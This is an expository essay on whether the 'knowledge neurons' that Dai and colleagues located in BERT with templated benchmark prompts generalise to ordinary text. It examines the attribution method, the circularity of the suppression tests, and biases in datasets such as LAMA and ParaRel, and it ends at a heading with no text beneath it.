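# Do Knowledge Neurons Found with Benchmark Prompts Generalise to Ordinary Text?

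## Facts, prompts and neurons: the background

A knowledge neuron is a single unit inside a language model that seems to help the model produce one particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They searched for these neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Their prompts were short sentences written for the purpose, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". People rarely write like that. Most text about Dublin mentions its status in passing or not at all, and a neuron that matters for the test sentence may not matter there. Whether it does affects how much researchers have learned about where a model stores facts, and whether anyone can correct a fact by adjusting a few neurons.

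### What a feed-forward layer computes

BERT, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. A stack of blocks then updates those vectors. Within a block, attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the blank can include information from the word "Ireland". A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. The model adds the output of both parts to the vector already there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

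Dai and colleagues write the feed-forward layer, leaving out some constant terms, as

FFN(H) = gelu(HW₁)W₂

H holds the incoming vectors, one per row. W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables of numbers) learned in training. The function gelu acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing most negative ones close to zero. In the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied, each vector has 768 numbers, and the layer expands it to 3,072 before shrinking it back to 768.

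Each of those 3,072 intermediate numbers belongs to one neuron. Take neuron i at a single position, where the incoming vector is h. Column i of W₁ has 768 entries. The model multiplies them by the entries of h, pair by pair, and adds up the products. The sum is large when h points in roughly the same direction as the column. Gelu of that sum is the neuron's activation, aᵢ. Row i of W₂, also 768 entries long, is what the neuron contributes to the output, and the activation sets how much of it goes in. Over all the neurons this comes to

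FFN(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂

where vᵢ is row i of W₂. So the column determines when a neuron is active, and the row determines what it then adds. BERT's twelve blocks contain 36,864 such neurons, and setting one activation to zero deletes one term from one of these sums.

Papers differ in whether they describe a neuron by rows or columns of the two matrices, though the neuron is the same object in each case. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, pair a column of the first matrix with a row of the second, as above. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) pairs a row of the first with a column of the second, which is correct when vectors are written as columns. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the formula in Dai's order but labels its parts using the other convention.

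*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the neurons of newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo, which have two input vectors where BERT's have one. The model compares h with both, passes one result through a function much like gelu, and multiplies the output by the other result. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. "Highly active" has no single meaning for these neurons, and results about BERT's neurons do not automatically carry over to them.

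### Why the layer looks like a memory

A key-value memory holds pairs of vectors. It compares a query with every key and returns a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. The sum above has that form, with the columns of W₁ as keys and the rows of W₂ as values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that it differs from an earlier design called neural memory only because neural memory forces the weights to add up to one.

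Geva and colleagues then examined what the keys and values contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 sampled keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings that activated it most, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as openings that end in "substitutes". In the higher layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the opening that most activated the corresponding key. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

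These findings are not yet about facts, and they are far from showing that a single neuron stores a fact such as the capital of Ireland. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

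The key-value reading has nevertheless lasted. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feed-forward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable parts. The two scored similarly on eight measures. On one, predicting properties of a text from a few activations, Llama-3.1-8B's neurons scored 0.876 and the autoencoder scored 0.879. But a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.837, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence that a neuron is interpretable.

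### Facts as triples, and the knowledge neuron claim

To look for a fact inside a layer, researchers first write it as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A template for the relation turns the triple into a prompt with the object missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. Researchers usually say the model "knows" the fact if "Dublin" has the highest probability.

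Dai and colleagues hypothesise that a model stores factual knowledge in its feed-forward layers and expresses each fact through a few neurons there. If so, suppressing those neurons should make the correct answer less probable, amplifying them should make it more probable, and the neurons should be more active when a text expresses the fact.

Their attribution score estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer. For the Dublin triple, it picked out two neurons, 2141 in layer 9 and 1122 in layer 10. They acknowledge that the setting is narrow, since the blank takes a single word and a text can express a fact more implicitly than a fill-in-the-blank sentence does. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reject the larger claim altogether. They argue that these layers hold "token expression patterns",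 regularities about which words go together, and that these should not be called knowledge.

### Three claims that "stores" runs together

Part of this dispute arises because the word "stores" is ambiguous. Saying that BERT stores the capital of Ireland in neuron 2141 could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

**The activation claim** is that the neuron is more active when a text expresses the fact. Testing it takes only observation, but the comparison texts should mention the same names without stating the fact. For example, a sentence that recommends Dublin as the best city in Ireland for a weekend contains both names but doesn't say that Dublin is the capital. If the neuron is as active there as on "Dublin is the capital of Ireland", it is responding to the names. A neuron can also pass this test and have almost no effect on the model's predictions. *Darkness Visible*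 (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that reliably marks tokens where the model is still uncertain. Setting this neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%.

**The causal claim** is that the neuron helps produce the answer, and only an intervention can support it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, set three conditions for a group of model components:

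- Necessity: with the group set to zero, the model loses the answer.
- Sufficiency: with "Ireland" replaced by a meaningless placeholder, pasting in the group's activations from the intact prompt brings "Dublin" back.
- Specificity: neither intervention disturbs other facts, or the same fact in other kinds of question.

Yona and colleagues tried similar tests on single neurons tied to a person or place. Multiplying the activation of one Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut a model's recall about him to 0.123 of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In the reverse experiment, they replaced names with an X, filled the X with the average vector of many entities, and then switched on one neuron, so the neuron was steering a representation that already existed. The right answer appeared among the model's top five guesses for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they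 switched on a neuron tied to someone else.

**The storage claim** is that the neuron holds the fact, and no single experiment settles it. A component can pass every causal test by directing information stored elsewhere. Balogh compares this to a highway sign, which redirects traffic when changed but does not contain the destination. Yona and colleagues are similarly careful and speak of "access points".

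A successful edit also doesn't prove that a fact is stored where the edit was made. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relation between the layers where a tracing method located a fact and the layers where rewriting it worked. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads chosen for their apparent link to truthfulness, but editing 16 heads chosen at random worked about as well. Their experiment concerned attention and truthfulness, but it shows the same problem with inferring where something is stored from where editing works.

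Evidence for storage would have to exclude such alternatives. "Dublin" should be missing from the vector that enters the neuron and present in what the neuron adds. Gerstner and Schütze use Ireland as the input and Dublin as the output to illustrate a neuron whose output differs from its input but is related to it. Equally strong changes to other neurons should not have the same effect, and the fact should change wherever the model uses it. Even this evidence might not be enough, since Elhelo and colleagues warn that recovering an answer from a small group of components does not mean that the group "fully" encodes the fact.

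### Five ways to leave the test prompt

Any of the three claims can hold on the prompts used to find the neurons and fail elsewhere. The table lists kinds of generalisation, roughly from easiest to hardest, with the two Dublin neurons as the example.

| Kind of generalisation | Example | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out paraphrase | "Ireland has its capital in ___" | Suppressing the neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" about as much as on the original prompts | The probability hardly moves |
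| Web text about the same fact | A travel blog that calls Dublin the capital | The neurons are active here, quiet in a blog that merely praises Dublin, and affect the answer | They are equally active in both, or active only where the wording resembles a template |
| Another language | "La capitale de l'Irlande est ___" | The same neurons of a multilingual model raise and lower "Dublin" | The French answer depends on other neurons |
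| Another domain or task | "True or false: Dublin is the capital of Ireland" | Suppression pushes the model towards guessing | The model still answers correctly |
| Free generation | A request for a short history of Ireland | Under suppression the text no longer names Dublin as the capital and is otherwise unharmed | Dublin is still the capital, or the writing falls apart |

The paraphrase must not have been used to choose the neurons. Dai and colleagues keep only neurons that many prompts for a fact have in common, so success on those same prompts is partly a result of the selection. Elhelo and colleagues avoid this by searching with five wordings and testing on two others. Niu and colleagues add a stricter requirement that if an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete the reversed sentence, in which Rome comes first.

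Wording on the web is uncontrolled, so sentences that share both names can state different things. In the sample that Dai and colleagues collected, the Dublin neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland". The average was 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin perhaps the country's most iconic destination, and −0.30 on a clumsy advertisement for a "Dublin experience". (Gelu never returns anything below about −0.17, so they presumably recorded these numbers before applying it.) Testing the activation claim requires pairs like these, but they don't test the causal claim.

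BERT-base is an English model, and Dai and colleagues left multilingual models for future work. French is also a weak test here, because Dublin is spelled the same in French and English. Irish, where Dublin is Baile Átha Cliath, would separate the fact from the spelling much better.

A change of task alters what the model has to do with a fact, so neurons found with one task may not matter in another. Elhelo and colleagues searched for separate groups of neurons and attention heads for each combination of fact and task. For facts about countries' official languages in one 7-billion-parameter model, removing the group for one task cut performance on that task by 29% to 89%, but cut performance on the same fact in other tasks by at most 8%. Because their search penalised overlap between tasks, the result shows that separable groups exist, but not that every group that matters for a fact is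 confined to one task.

Free generation is the hardest case because a shift in probability matters only if it changes the words the model produces. When Niu and colleagues suppressed neurons that govern agreement in phrases like "these students", the probabilities moved consistently, but at most 5.2% of BERT's choices flipped. A model that writes at length can also reach a fact in another way. When Elhelo and colleagues removed the components used to recall which country a landmark is in, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy when answering directly, depending on the task, but only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step first.

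## How the neurons are found

To find knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues gave every neuron an attribution score on each prompt for a fact, then kept the neurons that scored highly on most of those prompts. Some of the best-known numbers in the paper follow largely from how they set up this search.

### Scoring a neuron on one prompt

The score adapts integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) for estimating how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image, contributes to a network's output. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network changes slightly. Multiplying a pixel's value by its gradient gives a rough estimate of its contribution, but this fails where the output has levelled off. In the paper's example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays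 at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution of x is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

Dai and colleagues apply this to neurons, with an activation of zero as the baseline. Write ā for the activation a neuron has on the prompt, and P(a) for the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is held at a. The attribution score is

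Attr = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the gradient of that probability and α runs from 0 to 1. A computer cannot take the gradient at infinitely many points, so they take it at 20 equally spaced ones:

Attr ≈ (ā / 20) × [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "The capital of Ireland is ___" and the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, which drops to 0.30 when the neuron is set to zero. Suppose also that the gradient falls steadily from 0.15 at zero to 0.05 at the actual activation. Its average is 0.10, so the score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, equal to the drop in probability. The 20-point approximation gives 0.195. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, half the actual drop.

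The score of 0.20 equals 0.50 − 0.30 because adding up a function's rate of change over an interval gives its total change. So if the neuron varies alone, as the formula is written, its score is the answer's probability with the neuron minus the probability without it. The same number could be found by running the model twice, once with the neuron and once without it.

The method can miss neurons that matter. Dai and colleagues score neurons only at the position of the blank, so they miss any neuron that contributes earlier in the sentence, such as at the word "Ireland". A neuron whose activation is zero also scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the activation, even if the model's answer depends on that neuron being inactive. The same problem occurs with images. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that with a black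 baseline, the black parts of a picture get no credit, even when the picture shows a blackbird.

### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer

The formula varies one neuron and lets the rest of the network respond as usual. Doing this for every neuron in BERT-base would take 36,864 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, which would require half a million calculations a second, far more than their graphics cards could manage. If the code instead scales all the neurons in a layer together, from zero up to their actual activations, one calculation yields a gradient for all 3,072 of them, and the total drops to 2,160. The code therefore probably scales a whole layer at a time rather than varying each neuron separately.

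Varying a whole layer at once changes what a neuron's score means. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of everything that varies add up to the total change in the output. When a whole layer varies, its 3,072 scores add up to the effect of switching on the entire layer, and each neuron's score is a share of that joint effect. This share can be quite different from the neuron's effect by itself.

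Their paper gives the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zero as the baseline for both. When both are scaled up from zero together, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. Yet setting x₂ alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A layer-wide calculation would therefore miss a neuron like x₂, even though the answer depends on it completely. The opposite can happen with two neurons that substitute for each other. Removing either one alone may change nothing, in which case the formula gives each a score of zero, whereas layer-wide scaling divides the credit between them.

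So the formula gives a score of 0.20 in the Dublin example, but the program may return a higher or lower number for the same neuron. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The closest evidence is from *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024), which shifted the activations of randomly sampled neurons by up to 2 in either direction and measured how steeply the answer's probability rose or fell. Integrated gradients correlated with these slopes at 0.74 in BERT-base and 0.54 in Llama2-7B. Part of the mismatch is probably harmless, because the attribution score is a slope multiplied by the neuron's activation, while the measurement is only a slope.

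The theory behind integrated gradients also does not settle which calculation is better. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only a small family of methods meets a few reasonable requirements, using a proof from economics about how to divide a shared cost. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the proof does not directly apply to neural networks, because it assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a part of a network can easily lower the output. They repaired the proof by adding a requirement.

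### From many high scorers to a few

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. They expect some of these to be false positives, which respond to the sentence's grammar or vocabulary rather than to the fact. To remove them, they word each fact in several ways using ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates with about nine per relation on average. The templates for a product's maker include "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". A neuron that responds to the word "produced" should score high on the first and low on the others.

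The second stage therefore keeps only neurons that pass the cut-off on a large enough share of a fact's prompts. The required share starts at 70%, so with nine prompts a neuron has to pass on at least seven. Dai and colleagues then raise or lower this share for each relation until its facts have between two and five neurons on average.

This last adjustment fixes the number of neurons in advance. Even if a fact depended on fifty neurons to a similar degree, the procedure would still tighten the requirement to get down to a handful. The range of two to five neurons is therefore a setting, and it gives little evidence of how many neurons a fact needs. Niu and colleagues say Dai and colleagues argued that facts are localised to "a handful of 2-5 MLP neurons" (MLP is another name for the feed-forward layer), and Dai and colleagues' paper is easy to read that way.

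An earlier version of the paper is more informative on this point because it fixed the cut-off at 0.3 times the highest score and the share at 50%. The search then returned 5.99 neurons per fact. This suggests that only a few neurons stand out on most wordings. It doesn't show that the rest are unimportant, since tens of thousands of neurons below the cut-off could together contribute more than the six above it. Zhao and colleagues found no small group that accounted for most of the effect on the answer. When they ranked neurons by the size of their slopes and added the slopes up, the total kept climbing until nearly every neuron was included. About half of the neurons lowered the correct answer's probability when their activation rose, and a search for the highest positive scores leaves these out.

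Using several wordings removes neurons that depend on one phrasing, but the prompts for a fact still share a subject, an answer and a relation. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" whenever Ireland comes up would still pass, and so might one that does the same for the names of capitals in general. Removing these neurons would require negative examples, such as the same sentence about a different country. An independent replication on GitHub, *knowledge-neurons*, lists negative examples among its unfinished tasks.

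The replication's demonstration uses seven sentences to search for neurons behind the answer "Paris", but the sentences don't all express the same relation. Most are about Paris being the capital of France, one is about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and another is about France's most populous city. A neuron that scores well on all seven is unlikely to be specific to the capital relation. It more likely relates to Paris in general, or to producing the word.

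### The results on BERT-base

In the published version, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So the neurons differ a good deal from fact to fact, but they overlap noticeably when the relation is the same.

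The earlier version lists four neurons for (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku), including both of the Dublin neurons. One of the two, neuron 1122, also appears for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, which is Vienna, so it isn't specific to Ireland. Later work on relation-specific neurons examines whether such neurons are tied more to relations than to individual facts.

To test the causal claim, Dai and colleagues suppressed each fact's neurons by setting their activations to zero, amplified them by doubling the activations, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed in each case. The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35.

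| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, as a fraction of the highest score | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of prompts on which a neuron must pass | 50% | 70% at first, then adjusted |
| Neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Change under suppression | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Change under amplification | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Comparison | Same neurons, unrelated facts: −0.39% and −0.15% | Neurons chosen by activation alone: −1.47% and −1.27% |

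In the bottom row, the first figure of each pair is for suppression and the second is for amplification. The two versions use different comparisons, and each is useful for a different reason.

The activation baseline ranks neurons by how active they are on the prompts, regardless of their effect on the answer. Suppressing the neurons it selects hardly changes the answer's probability, and doubling their activations lowers it slightly. So a neuron can be among the most active in the network on "The capital of Ireland is ___" and have almost no influence on the probability of "Dublin". The result also rules out the possibility that interfering with any few highly active neurons would have done similar damage.

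The comparison with unrelated facts tests whether the neurons are specific to one fact. Suppressing neurons that were important for every prediction would also have lowered the probability of unrelated answers, and suppressing these hardly did. The replication *knowledge-neurons*, which used BERT-base-uncased and the earlier settings, found broadly the same pattern, but the probability of unrelated answers fell a little more. Its documentation suggests this may be because its "unrelated" fact was chosen at random and could have the same relation, or even be the same fact, whereas Dai and colleagues probably drew theirs from a different relation. If so, their test was easier to pass. Suppressing the two Dublin neurons may not affect the answer for the official language of the Solomon Islands, but it would very likely lower the probability of "Baku", since both neurons are also on Baku's list.

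### Why the suppression test is partly circular

The search picks neurons that raise the probability of the answer on a certain set of prompts. The test then removes those neurons and finds that the probability falls on the same prompts, which is to be expected given how the neurons were chosen.

With the formula as written, a neuron's score already measures the effect of suppressing it, which is how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron's activation is set to zero. The neuron in the example above scored 0.20 because the probability of "Dublin" drops from 0.50 to 0.30 without it, so testing for that drop adds nothing. The two can differ under layer-wide scaling or when several neurons are suppressed at once. The test can therefore show that the approximations worked well enough and how large the combined effect is, but this is mostly information about the search.

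Amplifying neurons adds less evidence than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues found that the answer's probability changes almost linearly with a single neuron's activation. In BERT-base, 96% of the neurons they sampled had a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. If the relationship is linear, doubling an activation raises the probability by as much as zeroing it lowers it. The published figures, a 31.17% rise and a 29.03% fall, are about what one would expect from this, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

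The activation baseline doesn't remove the circularity. Neurons chosen for their effect on the answer will nearly always affect it more than neurons chosen for something else, whether they store a fact, make a particular word more likely or respond to the phrasing of the templates. A fairer baseline would be neurons chosen for their effect on other sentences with the same answer, such as sentences where "Dublin" is the setting of a novel.

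The search selects the best few of 36,864 candidate neurons using about nine short sentences. Some will rank highly because of peculiarities in those sentences, and their effect should shrink on new ones. Requiring agreement among the prompts helps, but the search holds none back to check the result, whereas Elhelo and colleagues held back two wordings in their later search.

When Dai and colleagues compared how active the neurons are on different kinds of text, they used sentences collected from the web. They had found the neurons with ParaRel prompts, and wrote that using those prompts for the comparison would be "somewhat unfair". The paper's code is in Hunter-DDM's *knowledge-neurons* repository, which is separate from the replication of the same name. Its instructions list one script that changes activations and another that checks activations on the crawled sentences. On text the search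 had not used, the paper tests only whether the neurons activate, not what happens when they are suppressed. Evidence that the neurons control answers in general has to come from suppressing them on such text.

### Early objections on LessWrong

A month after the paper by Dai and colleagues first appeared, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work, shared it as probably the most exciting machine learning paper of that year. A commenter whom others in the thread call Paul accepted that interfering with about six neurons could disrupt the retrieval of a fact, but he doubted most of what people might infer from this. His figures came from the paper's first version.

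His first objection was that removing the neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by only about 40%, so the model presumably still got many of these facts right and certainly retained a lot of information about them. The original poster replied that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would count as progress, but that the paper had not necessarily done so. A 40% fall in probability does not mean that 40% of the fact was stored in those neurons, because removing them could also disrupt the recall of a fact stored elsewhere. In the published version, the fall is smaller, at about 29%.

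Paul also argued that nothing ruled out other functions for the same neurons. Removing 0.02% of the neurons lowered the probability of other correct answers by about 0.4%. The paper called this almost unchanged, but he thought it was a lot for so few neurons. BERT's training used dropout, which switches off a random 10% of units at a time so that the network learns to work without them. At the rate reported in the paper, he calculated, removing 10% of the neurons would make correct answers 50 times less probable. His arithmetic seems wrong, since a loss of 0.4% repeated 500 times reduces a probability about sevenfold. That is still more than a network trained with dropout should lose, and the poster agreed that the number looked rather large. The neurons may well matter more for their own fact than for others and still do many other things.

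Several of his other points concern the interpretation:

- He doubted that integrated gradients was important, and expected that a direct search for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would do at least as well.
- A rise under amplification is what one would see if the neurons merely had a large gradient on those prompts. He thought it counted slightly against the idea of retrieval, where turning up the volume should not help so much.
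- A network has little reason to give each fact its own neurons, because spreading facts over combinations of neurons is much more efficient.
- Of the web sentences naming both Azerbaijan and Baku, those that activated the neurons most also contained the word "capital". Neurons selected on prompts about all three would probably show this pattern whatever their function.

Later results support the first two fairly well. Zhao and colleagues took a single gradient and corrected its sign using the neuron's activation. In BERT-base, the result had a correlation of 0.9998 with the measured slopes, compared with 0.74 for integrated gradients. In Llama2-7B, the neurons they chose this way also affected the answer more than those chosen by integrated gradients, and the method took less than a hundredth of the computing time. The straight-line relationship they found is another form of the large-gradient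 explanation.

On the third point, the poster reasonably answered that he too was surprised the paper used individual neurons instead of combinations, but that an effect visible even in single neurons was more likely to be real. This supports the causal claim but adds little to the storage claim, because a few neurons can strongly affect an answer that a much larger group produces. Paul also criticised the evidence that the neurons can be used to edit facts, which then consisted of three examples. The poster conceded that he might have been too trusting, noted that all of it was testable, and added to his post that the sceptical view seemed "quite reasonable".

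### What later methods hold constant

Every method of this kind holds one thing constant, varies another, and looks for neurons that stay important throughout, so its results depend on what it holds constant. Dai and colleagues hold the fact constant and vary the wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to multilingual models, adapting integrated gradients to the models' architecture. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) examines whether rewording a fact changes the neurons associated with it.

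Some methods hold the relation constant and vary the subjects and answers, which filters out neurons for Dublin or Baku and keeps neurons for capitals. Dai and colleagues did this in an experiment on erasing relations such as place of birth, using the 20 neurons that turned up most often among the relation's facts. Other methods, like the one Yona and colleagues used for Barack Obama, ask different questions about the same person or place and look for neurons that matter for all of them.

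Some searches no longer target a particular piece of knowledge. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies integrated gradients to both feed-forward and attention layers to find neurons that help a model tell true statements from false ones on any subject. Other searches target the neurons behind answers longer than one word. All of these may be called knowledge neurons, but meeting the criteria of one search does not show that a neuron meets those of the others. For example, a neuron found by varying only the wording of "The capital of Ireland is ___" could be about Ireland, capitals, or the word "Dublin".

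## What a correct answer on a curated prompt shows

Researchers built most of these prompt datasets to measure what a model knows or to test edits to its knowledge. Using them to look for knowledge neurons adds the assumption that a model that answers correctly has recalled the fact. The model may instead have guessed or used a hint in the prompt.

### The datasets

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to test whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. The largest part of LAMA draws on *T-REx* (2018), which contains 11 million matches between fact triples in the public database Wikidata and the summaries of Wikipedia articles. Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each and wrote one template per relation. They kept only facts whose answer is a single token, because with longer answers the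 scores would also have depended on choices about how a model generates text.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel to test whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They started from LAMA's templates and added machine-generated paraphrases that they judged correct, phrasings they found in Wikipedia, and some of their own. This gave 328 templates for 38 relations. Graduate students who were shown 156 pairs of templates agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

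Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, leaving 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. They report an average of 8.63 templates per relation, but that is also the average for all 38 relations, and dropping those with the fewest templates should have raised it. Their totals give about 9.1 prompts per fact.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) derived CounterFact from ParaRel to test knowledge editing. Each record pairs a true fact with a false answer for an editing method to insert. It also includes reworded prompts and prompts about other subjects with the same true answer. If the fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, another subject might be the Louvre. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA to cover both obscure and famous subjects, and measured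 popularity by Wikipedia page views.

| Dataset | Size | Wordings per fact | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, T-REx part | 34,039 facts, 41 relations | 1 | One token |
| ParaRel, as used for knowledge neurons | 27,738 facts, 34 relations | About 9 | One token |
| CounterFact | 21,919 records | 3 | 749 different answers |
| PopQA | About 14,000 questions, 16 relations | 1 | Any length |

The prompts in all four datasets mostly name the subject in full and express one relation in one short sentence. Ordinary text may refer to Ireland as "the country", state several facts in one sentence and depend on earlier sentences for its meaning. The single-token rule excludes nearly all full names of people and many place names. A handful of researchers wrote or approved the templates, and because ParaRel started from LAMA and CounterFact from ParaRel, an odd choice in LAMA can carry over to the other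 two.

Models also recall facts about popular subjects more reliably. In 2022 a GPT-3 model correctly answered about 35% of PopQA's questions but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Current models still have this gap. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity and found that GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts it produced, rose from 0.242 for the least popular group to 0.387 for the most popular. PopQA samples popular subjects more heavily than they occur in Wikidata, because otherwise most of its questions would have been about obscure ones. Neurons found with well-known facts may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles less familiar ones.

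### From a correct answer to a neuron

The argument against reading too much into neurons found on such prompts has five steps:

1. A localisation method selects neurons that raise the probability of the correct answer on a set of prompts.
2. Researchers interpret those neurons as part of recalling the fact, which assumes that the model got the answer by recall.
3. A model can also get the answer from a template's bias towards common answers, from a name that hints at a nationality, or by guessing.
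4. When it does, the selected neurons carry the shortcut.
5. The neurons will then stop affecting the answer where the shortcut is absent, even in text about the same fact.

For BERT's knowledge neurons, the assumption of recall is especially weak, because the search Dai and colleagues describe does not check whether BERT ranks the right answer first. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-base got 63.0% of facts right in at least one wording, even when they restricted its choices to the possible answers for each relation. The two groups used largely the same facts. So for roughly a third of the facts, Dai and colleagues were probably searching for neurons that express a fact BERT could not produce in any wording.

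Requiring a neuron to matter across many wordings does not filter out the effect of a hint in the subject's name, because the name is in every prompt. It also does little to filter out the effect of a common answer that most of the templates make likely.

Whether the neurons would then fail on ordinary text depends on the shortcut. If the words "was born in" make "London" more likely, the effect should disappear when a text gives someone's birthplace in other words. But a person's Italian-sounding name also appears in newspaper articles about them, so neurons that respond to the name could pass a test on web text and would fail only for people whose names are misleading.

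### Templates that favour common answers

In the T-REx part of LAMA, a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was right 22.0% of the time, and BERT-large was right 32.3% of the time. Petroni and colleagues reported this baseline and warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences.

The gap between BERT-large and the baseline depends on the type of relation. For relations that pair each subject with its own answer, such as capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. For relations where a subject can have several answers, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%. The Dublin example is of the first type, where a bias towards common answers explains least, so it may make knowledge neurons in general look better than they are.

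*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the bias directly with a second dataset, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA and a similar number of facts, but every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The distribution of its answers hardly adapted to the new dataset. The five most common correct answers for a relation covered 7.8% of the facts on average, whereas the five answers BERT gave most often made up 52.2% of its predictions.

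Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject adjusts it.

That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. Spreading the answers evenly also makes rare answers more frequent, and BERT has probably learned less about those, so some of the drop may come from missing knowledge instead of bias. BERT's 16.5% is also far above the 1.7% that a fixed answer would score on WIKI-UNI. The subject clearly matters for many predictions, but we can't tell which ones from overall accuracy.

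The same study shows that a template can score better because its wording favours the dataset's common answers. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, although it states a different relation. This undermines Petroni and colleagues' argument that a single hand-written template gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better wording might bring out more.

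Newer models have a similar tendency on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models and found that they tend to choose the better-known options. The correct option was often less popular than the wrong ones, so this bias would often lower accuracy on those questions, whereas it raises accuracy on LAMA.

### Names that hint at the answer

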